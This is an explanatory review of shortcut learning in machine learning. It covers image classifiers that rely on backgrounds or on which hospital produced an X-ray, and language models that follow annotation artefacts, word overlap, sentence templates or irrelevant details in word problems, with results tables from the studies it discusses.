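Unlike a standard classifier, the researchers' model uses pretrained systems to divide an image into regions, scores each region against a list of named visual concepts, and adds up the weighted scores to get an answer. After training it on Waterbirds, the researchers tested it on the full set of regions. They then made two masked versions of each image. One kept only the pixels inside the regions the model had selected, mostly the bird, and filled the rest with the image's average colour. The other kept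 only the pixels outside those regions.

| Input | Average | Two majority groups | Two minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 84.7% | 97.6% and 98.2% | 70.5% and 77.0% |
| Bird only | 84.1% | 88.7% and 89.3% | 78.1% and 84.1% |
| Background only | 61.3% | 90.6% and 97.3% | 30.3% and 34.5% |

The model classified 70.5% of its worst group correctly on full images and 78.1% with the background removed. Accuracy on the other minority group rose by a similar amount. The birds themselves therefore contained enough information to correct some of the mistakes, but the background had been overriding it. In the majority groups, where the background had been helping, removing it lowered accuracy by about nine points. Average accuracy barely changed because the two effects nearly cancelled out.

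The model's 30.3% accuracy from the background alone is well below the roughly 50% it would get by guessing if it took nothing from the background. The background therefore led it to the wrong answer on about 70% of these images. In the majority groups, the same cue led to the right answer more than 90% of the time. A rule that used only the background would score 0% on these images and 100% in the majority groups, so the model had learned something fairly close to that rule, alongside what it had learned about birds.

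The exact figures depend on the masks, which came from the model's own regions and could miss part of a bird or include some scenery. The masked versions were also single pictures, while the full input was a collection of regions. This change of format probably doesn't explain the improvement in the minority groups, because a version of the model trained on whole images did slightly worse on its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained much more from a plain grey background, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

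### When is using the background an error?

A common objection is that the background is legitimate evidence. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that people use context too, and that context may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted.

The masking test supports this objection up to a point. Using the background raised the model's accuracy by about nine points in the majority groups and lowered it by about seven in the minority groups. If 5% of images had a mismatched background, as in the training set, average accuracy would rise by about eight points. It would fall only if more than about 55% of images were mismatched. Someone who cares only about average accuracy would therefore want the model to use the background, even in data much less skewed than Waterbirds.

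Some of the mistakes in the minority groups would also be reasonable given the training data, in which landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1. An ideal statistician who had learned from these images would need evidence stronger than 62 to 1 from the bird itself before calling a bird on land a waterbird. A clear view of a pelican would easily provide that evidence, but a view of a small brown bird in profile may not.

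This reasoning fails when the mix of scenes changes, as in the balanced test set, where a classifier that still applies the old ratio makes avoidable mistakes.

A network can also give the background more weight than even its training data warrant, as Hermann and colleagues found on their version of Waterbirds. The value of context cannot justify this excess reliance.

### Swapping the backgrounds of ordinary photographs

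Another objection to Waterbirds is that its collages are artificial. Xiao and colleagues used collages only to test networks that had been trained on ordinary photographs.

"Noise or Signal" (Xiao et al., 2020) groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images per class. It then cuts out each object and pastes it onto the background of another photograph. In one version of the test, the background comes from a photograph of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In a second version, it comes from a randomly chosen class, so the dog might appear in front of coral from a fish photograph.

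The researchers measured reliance on the background as the difference in accuracy between these two versions. Comparing the second version with the original photographs would have been misleading, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which also cause mistakes.

The table gives results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained only on photographs from the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet.

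| Test images | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| New background, same class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| New background, random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Difference between the last two | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

Across all the networks tested, the difference was 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet. So networks trained on natural photographs learn to rely on backgrounds, but the object still determines most answers, and a typical network loses far less than it would on Waterbirds.

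Xiao and colleagues conclude that training on all of ImageNet makes networks less dependent on the background. The low score on backgrounds alone supports this, but the smaller difference between matching and random backgrounds is weaker evidence. The two ResNet-50 networks did about equally well when the background came from a random class, and the one trained on all of ImageNet had a smaller difference mainly because it did worse on matching backgrounds.

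In the same study, the researchers found, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. They searched many backgrounds for the most harmful one, so this figure doesn't predict how often a network would fail in ordinary use. A few backgrounds were very effective. The strongest insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of objects that weren't insects.

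The researchers also report that networks "require" the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This figure is the share of images that a network classified correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly on a random background. A damaged outline or a misleading new background could also cause such a mistake, so some of these images may not have needed their own background.

Collecting more data may not make a classifier less dependent on the background. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on datasets whose sizes varied 16-fold. More data improved accuracy, but the difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds stayed almost the same, as one would expect if the additional photographs contain the same correlations. Dividing the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the difference by only 2.3 points. Neither the amount of data nor the number of classes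 explains why training on all of ImageNet gave a smaller difference, and the researchers leave this open.

More accurate networks tended to classify images with swapped backgrounds more reliably. They were also better at classifying backgrounds alone, so they hadn't just learned to ignore them. They apparently extracted more information from both the foreground and the background.

### Animals at new camera locations

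Camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's movement or body heat, provide a test with images that nobody arranged. Each camera photographs the same patch of ground repeatedly, and each location has its own mix of species, so a network that recognises the location can make a fairly good guess at the animal.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations. The species stayed the same because all the cameras were in the same region.

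The network misclassified 19.1% of animals at the familiar locations and 41.0% at the new ones. The researchers think the mix of species is unlikely to explain the increase, because it was similar overall in both sets. When they counted a burst of up to five pictures as correct if the network got any one of them right, the error rate still nearly doubled, from 14.9% to 28.7%.

To test whether the background caused the gap in error rates, another network was trained and tested on images cropped to the animal. Its error rate was 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations.

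The background probably explains some of the gap, but this test can't measure how much. A rectangular crop retains some background, and cropping also enlarges the animal, which makes it easier to recognise anywhere. The animals also look different across locations because some cameras use infrared light and others a white flash, and because the animals pass at different distances and angles. The study is strong evidence that natural data can cause large failures in new places, but it is weaker evidence about the background in particular than Xiao and colleagues' swaps, which change little else.

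The often-cited example of a cow on a beach also comes from this paper, where it was an illustration rather than an experiment. Beery and colleagues ran three photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. The first tag for a cow in an alpine pasture was "cow". The top five tags for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that accuracy sometimes falls catastrophically in an entirely new region, because the background changes and the region has species that the network has never seen. They responded by using a general animal detector first and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled images from the new region. More recently, *WildIng* (2026) uses the 2018 images together with photographs from the Serengeti to study the shift between an African savanna and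 the American Southwest.

### Hospitals in chest X-rays

A chest X-ray contains traces of where it was taken, even though it has no scenery. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

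A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One influential cue was the marker that labels the left or right side of the body. The hospital was therefore very easy to extract from the image, and it was also highly predictive of pneumonia.

The researchers then trained a network to detect pneumonia in images from NIH and Mount Sinai together. They measured its performance using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

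| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana (not used in training) | 0.815 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together, using only the hospital's pneumonia rate | 0.861 |

The rule in the last row ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs. In about 73% of all possible pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a healthy one, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so the rule ranks these pairs correctly. The same effect explains how the network could score 0.931 on the combined images but much less within either hospital, where differences between the hospitals don't help.

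The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 at a new hospital could have other causes. The hospitals labelled their images differently, for example, and Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figure is imprecise. Zech and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital.

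When both training hospitals had the same rate of the disease, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, performance improved on new images from those two hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that networks use the hospital to predict the disease when the two are correlated. The hospitals and the method of labelling were the same in every version, so neither can explain the difference.

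X-rays also make it harder to say when such a cue is legitimate. The network could also recognise the department within a hospital, which is real evidence of how likely a patient is to have pneumonia. But the doctor who reads the result usually knows the department already, and may count this evidence twice if nobody realises that the network's score includes it.

### Models trained on web-scale data

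Newer image models learn from much larger and more varied collections. CLIP and its successors, such as SigLIP 2, train on web images paired with captions and learn to give each image and its caption similar representations. They can then classify a new image by comparing its representation with that of each class name and choosing the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the task. Any reliance on the background must therefore come from the original training or the wording of the class names.

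In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), Zaazou and Thomas tested fairly small versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer tested a much larger version of CLIP, as well as SAM3 (a model that outlines objects) and Qwen3-VL-Thinking (a multimodal chat model from 2025). The last row shows their ResNet-50 with standard training.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
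|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 72.4% | 50.9% |
| CLIP, smaller version | 74.5% | 51.3% |
| CLIP, larger version | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM3 | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, with instructions to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds | 93.6% | 74.9% |

None of the zero-shot models matched the small network trained on the biased images. The larger version of CLIP averaged 60.0%, only ten points more than the background-only rule would get on balanced images. The two teams' CLIP results aren't directly comparable, because their set-ups may have differed in more than model size, but they show no sign that a larger model solves the problem.

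Some of these errors may come more from the wording of the labels than from the backgrounds. "Landbird" is an unusual word, and a model that recognises a warbler might not connect it with that label. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", which could lead the model to favour that label for pictures of lakes. A trained classifier doesn't have this problem, because it learns the two categories from examples.

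Zaazou and Thomas also offer an explanation based on the models' representations. They made 300,000 collages from random objects and random backgrounds, and compared the representation of each collage with the sum of the representations of its two parts. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction. Among models of similar size, the average similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns from images without captions.

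If a representation is roughly a sum of this kind, then so is its similarity to a class name:

score for a class ≈ contribution of the object + contribution of the background.

A lake can therefore add directly to the score for "waterbird", regardless of which bird is in front of it. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar additive pattern in a ResNet-50's scores. Zaazou and Thomas say only that the strong encoding of backgrounds may account for the errors. Their caution is justified, because a general-purpose model needs to represent the background, for instance to find a picture of "a dog on a beach". The background becomes a problem when a classifier uses it to choose a label that should depend only on the object.

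Broad training data has helped on some tasks. Roder and Schweighofer also used Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six environments. The training images link each breed to particular environments, and the test images change those links. Across six versions of the task, worst-group accuracy was 79.6% to 92.4% for the larger CLIP model, 72.8% to 85.7% for Qwen3-VL, and 34.5% to 89.1% for a ResNet-50 with standard training.

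Roder and Schweighofer attribute the good zero-shot results to the many dogs in web-scale data and to the lack of a strong link between these breeds and these environments. This suggests a limit to what more data can do. A link between corgis and deserts is an accident of one dataset, and a larger collection will show corgis in many settings. But ducks and gulls spend much of their time near water, so a larger collection will probably contain the same correlation. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with dataset size suggests the same limit.

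Chat models have one advantage over the other systems because a user can tell them what to ignore. On Waterbirds, Qwen3-VL performed significantly worse without an instruction to ignore the background. But the instruction only helps if the user already suspects that the model relies on the background, and even with it, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on its worst group was only 70.6%.

*SpurLens* (2025) is an automated system that proposes possible spurious cues for an object, without anyone specifying them in advance, and measures how a multimodal chat model's performance changes when each cue is present or absent. Its developers applied it to objects from ImageNet and COCO, another collection of ordinary photographs, and concluded that the models were "still highly susceptible" to spurious correlations. They discarded some of the proposed cues to avoid detection errors, which probably made the largest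 effects look smaller than they were. The method can't show why a model relies on a cue, and these measurements don't cover chat models released since, which may do better.

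## When do language models follow surface patterns instead of meaning?

A language model is most likely to follow a surface pattern when wording predicted the answer in its training data and few examples broke the pattern. The clearest cases come from 2018 and 2019, when researchers trained models on one dataset and tested them on sentences where the pattern failed. Later models did much better on those tests, but many still lost accuracy when a question had unusual wording or an irrelevant detail. It's often hard to tell whether such a failure comes from a surface pattern, memorised answers or the test itself.

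### Answering without the premise

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task behind the MultiNLI dataset. Each example pairs two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, and "neutral" otherwise. Researchers gave crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. In SNLI, an earlier dataset based on photo captions, one premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The worker wrote that at least three people were there (entailment), that the woman was selling the sticks to support her family (neutral), and that she was not accepting any money for them (contradiction).

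Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The intended task requires comparing each hypothesis with its premise, but the classifier correctly labelled 67% of SNLI's test examples and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI's without seeing the premises. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

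The classifier was using annotation artefacts, which are patterns left by the habits of crowdworkers who have to write many sentences quickly. Negation signalled contradiction. To write something that was certainly true, workers often chose a vaguer word ("animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar) or replaced an exact number with "some" or "at least". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made neutral hypotheses longer. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. Even "cat" signalled contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

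Annotators may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave an example caption about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment described them as "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence added "to catch a stick".

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models also used the artefacts by dividing each test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). The best of the three models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively.

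"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that models trained to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise rely heavily on artefacts, which are patterns in the hypothesis that hint at the label. The evidence is that models did worse on "hard" examples, which a simple classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis, than on the "easy" ones it got right. But the models were still right about most of the hard examples, so they must also have compared the two sentences. Some artefacts are also legitimate evidence. The word "animal" hints at entailment, for example, partly because a sentence about an animal often does follow from one about a dog. Deleting the easy examples is therefore a poor remedy, because it removes legitimate evidence along with the misleading patterns. It can also create a new artefact. If all the contradictions containing "no" disappeared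 from the data, "no" would start to point to the other two labels, entailment and neutral.

### The word-overlap test

Besides relying on artefacts in the hypothesis, a model can compare the hypothesis with the premise superficially. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models used three rules of thumb. The broadest is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. A narrower rule requires those words to be adjacent and in the same order, and the narrowest also requires them to form a complete grammatical unit in the premise.

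All three rules often give the right answer. To test whether models rely on them, researchers built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. The rule being tested gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows, for each rule, a pair on which it fails, along with the scores of BERT, then one of the strongest pretrained language models, after training on MultiNLI.

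| Rule | Premise and hypothesis where the rule fails | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Same words in sequence | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Complete unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

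BERT's 84% score on MultiNLI's own test set did not reveal how poorly it does when a rule is wrong. The three older models in the study did even worse, scoring at most 11% wherever a rule was wrong. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the experiment with standard training and got a similar result. BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% (±9.8 points) on the pairs where the same-words rule fails.

HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on it, though three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on pairs where the first sentence entails the second (75%) and pairs where it doesn't (77%), so their mistakes don't fit the shortcut rules that HANS tests. BERT's errors were almost all on pairs without entailment, and that imbalance is better evidence of a shortcut than a low average would be.

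The training data explains much of this behavior. Among MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that support the same-words rule and 261 that contradict it, so the exceptions are about 11% of the pairs that bear on the rule. For the two narrower rules, the share is about 5%. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

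BERT could probably distinguish subjects from objects before it was trained on MultiNLI. Other researchers had found that the same pretrained model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires this distinction. After training on MultiNLI, though, it got 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". McCoy and colleagues think this relatively short training is unlikely to have erased the knowledge. More likely, nothing in MultiNLI trained the model to use the distinction for inference. This resembles the networks whose representations still contained information about the bird even though their last layer gave more weight to the background.

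Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% on all six parts of HANS without lowering its score on MultiNLI. But BERT still hadn't fully learned to compare meanings. In a follow-up, the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, including passives whose hypothesis follows from the premise. BERT then got every one of those passives wrong, probably because all the passives in the added data were examples of non-entailment and it had learned to use the passive as a new shortcut.

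### Later models on inference

Larger models have mostly stopped making the mistakes that HANS was designed to catch. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on the same three rules without training it for the task. GPT-4's lowest score was 96.7% for the same-words rule, 73.5% for words in sequence and 80.0% for complete units. Asking it to reason step by step raised the lowest score for complete units to 94.0% but reduced the lowest score for words in sequence to 61.3%. GPT-4 remained weak on negation, scoring 54.3% on a set built around it, compared with 85.6% on ordinary pairs.

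GPT-4 is an old model by now, and it was trained years after HANS became public, so some of its success could come from having seen the test. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis addressed this problem directly by removing all the nouns from inference examples and measuring how well eight large language models could still label them. Without nouns, a reader often can't tell what a sentence is about, but words such as "never" and "because" remain.

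Their main measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

share kept = (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on normal text − chance).

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on normal MultiNLI pairs. Without any nouns, it kept 70% of its lead over chance, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%. The researchers repeated the measurement on *Adversarial NLI*, whose creators asked annotators to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that models given only the hypothesis do poorly on it, so the dataset should offer fewer clues of the kind that Gururangan and colleagues found.

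| Model | Share kept on MultiNLI | Share kept on *Adversarial NLI* |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a BERT-like model trained for the task) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answers directly kept much more on MultiNLI. Size made little difference. A version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion weights kept 68%, about the same as the one with 32 billion. Grok 4.7 was the exception. This doesn't establish that its reasoning made the difference, because the result comes from one model on 400 examples per task, and its accuracy on normal MultiNLI pairs was unusually low at 71.8%.

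The gap between the two datasets could mean that the models had memorised MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied. Among other checks, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of the OLMo models. They found the premises of 21% of MultiNLI examples, compared with over 70% in the first two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, which draws on Wikipedia. If exposure made models robust, they should have done better on *Adversarial NLI*. Only seven of 80 comparisons between examples with familiar and unfamiliar premises showed a clear difference, and these differences went in both directions.

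Searching the training data for a premise is a fairly weak check, because finding it doesn't mean that the model saw the labelled example. The researchers' best evidence is a set of 368 new examples based on text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitate MultiNLI's style and others avoid its best-known clues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models, including Grok, kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style examples than on the others. Removing function words such as "not" and "because" instead reversed this difference. Memorisation can't explain the first result, and the second makes it unlikely that the MultiNLI-style examples were just easier.

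However, two other language models wrote most of the new hypotheses and may have exaggerated the patterns in MultiNLI. The experiment also shows only that models can use these clues when little other information is left. A person labeling a sentence without nouns would probably rely on the word "never" too, but would still read the nouns if they were there.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

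*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines a more abstract clue than particular words, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. It defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If questions about geography often follow this template and questions about food rarely do, a model might learn to respond to the template itself with the name of a country.

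The researchers test for this by changing a prompt in ways that separate its grammar from its meaning. They illustrate the five variants with Paris:

| Variant | Example | Template kept? | Meaning kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
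| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be responding to its grammatical pattern. Relying on that pattern could also cause mistakes on sensible questions, such as naming a country when someone asks about food in Paris.

For the main experiment, Shaib and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia as pairs, such as a place and its country or a book and its genre. They covered 17 kinds of relation and gave each its own template, which they deliberately worded neutrally. For countries, for example, they wrote that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the answer. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 such sentences (1, 7 and 13 billion weights). Then they tested each pair once with its training template (in-domain) and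 once with a template from another relation (cross-domain).

| Model and test | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, in-domain | 93% | 91% | 90% | 24% | 53% |
| 1B, cross-domain | 42% | 40% | 41% | 25% | 44% |
| 7B, in-domain | 92% | 91% | 90% | 22% | 75% |
| 7B, cross-domain | 51% | 43% | 49% | 27% | 63% |
| 13B, in-domain | 94% | 93% | 93% | 13% | 84% |
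| 13B, cross-domain | 40% | 42% | 56% | 24% | 50% |

For the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 7B model, accuracy on the exact wording fell from 92% to 51% when the template came from another relation. Accuracy fell by about as much or more for the other sizes, and the versions without instruction tuning showed similar drops. Larger models were more accurate on in-domain paraphrases. When the grammar changed but the meaning didn't, the 1B model lost 40 points and the 13B model lost 10.

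Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in ordinary training data. They used two tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions with fixed templates: judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and natural language inference (E-SNLI). They couldn't control which templates a model had seen with which examples. Instead, they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if the model answered wrongly. They then compared the two groups on new variants. For the synonym variant, the scores were:

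| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain | Sentiment140, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |

OLMo-2-7B, the only one of the four models known to have been trained on these tasks, has a clear gap. Llama-4-Maverick has almost no gap on E-SNLI, where its scores on the other variants also differed by at most four points. Shaib and colleagues also report that the link between templates and subjects can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

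### Is "France" a mistake?

"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has no correct answer, but a reader might reasonably assume that the writer meant to ask something about Paris and guess "France". On this view, a model that responds "France" is answering the question the writer probably meant to ask.

The table suggests that the example is less typical than it looks. After fine-tuning, OLMo-2 gave the expected answer to only 13% to 24% of in-domain disfluent prompts, although these kept the template intact. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to trigger the answer, the model should have scored close to the 90% or more it reached on antonym prompts. Under Shaib and colleagues' scheme, a model that has linked templates to subjects should do well on both kinds of broken prompt. OLMo-2 did well only on the antonym prompts, so it probably relied on something closer to the general sense or style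 of the wording than on grammar alone.

The antonym scores are hard to interpret too. In the antonym version of the country template, a place is "perceived to lack a superficial detachment" from the answer. Lacking a detachment is roughly the same as having a connection, so the original answer still fits. A better example is GPT-4o-mini's response to a question about a tweet labelled positive. Asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", it answered "positive". The question is grammatical and clear, so this answer is harder to explain as an attempt to repair a garbled question. But the paper lists only a few such answers.

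The drop between domains survives this objection. The exact sentences are fluent in both tests, so there is nothing to repair.

A more serious problem is the design of the training set. Each relation had one neutrally worded template, so the model could tell only from the template whether to name a country, a capital or a continent. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence saying that the United Kingdom has "a fundamental association with" something. It wrote "England", which counted as an error because the expected answer was London. But "England" is a sensible answer, and it may even be the better one given how the model had learned to read this template.

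The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to treat a sentence pattern as a signal, and that neither a larger model nor earlier instruction training prevents this. This is expected when no training example contradicts the pattern. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training data creates such a link, since real questions about capitals come in many forms and usually contain the word "capital".

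The tests on natural data were supposed to fill this gap, but they sort templates by whether the model answered correctly. Suppose a model fails on some instructions for reasons unrelated to their subject. The procedure would label those instructions cross-domain, and the model would probably fail on their synonyms too. In-domain scores would then be higher than cross-domain scores even without any link between grammar and subject. Some of the samples also seem to be tiny. Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are 33%, 67%, 83% and 50%, all multiples of one sixth. The result for OLMo-2-7B is consistent with a learned link but is weak evidence for one.

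Memorisation could also explain why a model answers a garbled question, but not the drop in the fine-tuning experiment. A model trained on text where "Paris" appears next to "France" thousands of times might produce "France" whenever it is given "Paris". But a model that had only memorised such pairs would give the same answer under any template.

Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama-4-Maverick's even scores on E-SNLI as memorisation. However, their tests change the instruction and leave the text to be judged intact, so a capable model could also work out the task from the sentence pair and the list of possible labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found something similar with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions without the usual clues in the hypothesis. Models did well on damaged versions of it, largely because they could answer many of the questions from biomedical knowledge. New test items,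 like the ones in their inference experiment, can rule out memorised answers, but they can't show whether a model followed a surface pattern or made a sensible guess based on knowledge.

Surface patterns can be far cruder than grammar, and article length is one example. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a classifier on Urdu news in which the fake articles were 3.4 times as long as the real ones. The classifier then labelled 99.7% of a balanced second collection as fake.

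### Altered word problems

School mathematics offers a cleaner test, because an altered problem still has a definite answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In another version of the test, they also inserted a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

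In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
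|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing the names and numbers in math problems lowered the scores of most of the 25 models they tested, though it made little difference to the strongest ones. They took the decline as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

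Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of these models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty among the 100 problems. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant with any of four other prompt formats. With only 100 underlying problems, the test could easily miss a small real decline, so these results don't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected, but they leave little support for a general conclusion about reasoning.

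Długosz and colleagues didn't re-test the problems with irrelevant remarks, but the drops of 15 to 57 points on these are too large to be explained by somewhat bigger numbers. The models probably learned to use every number in a problem, because nearly every number in a school problem belongs in the calculation. That rule fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number. Llama3-8B did no better after seeing eight worked examples that each contained an irrelevant remark and left it out of the solution.

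Some of the altered problems, though not the kiwi problem, can reasonably be read in more than one way. In one, the task is to find how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39 instead of the expected $60. A student might well make the same mistake, because people usually assume that the details in a question are there for a reason.

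All of these scores come from 2024 models. Even among those, an irrelevant remark lowered o1-preview's score about half as much as GPT-4o's, so the scores are a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would do.

### What failure on altered inputs shows

Mirzadeh and colleagues went beyond what their scores showed when they hypothesised that the language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning. AI models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A model can therefore produce long, original arguments while others of the same general kind get a school problem wrong because of an irrelevant detail, so brittleness on some inputs doesn't prove a general inability to reason.

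McCoy and colleagues' results already suggested a more modest reading. BERT failed HANS completely on some sentence types, then passed after training on a fairly small number of additional examples. Such a failure shows what a model does with a certain kind of input after a certain kind of training. Finding out whether it could do better with different training, clearer instructions or time to reason takes another experiment.

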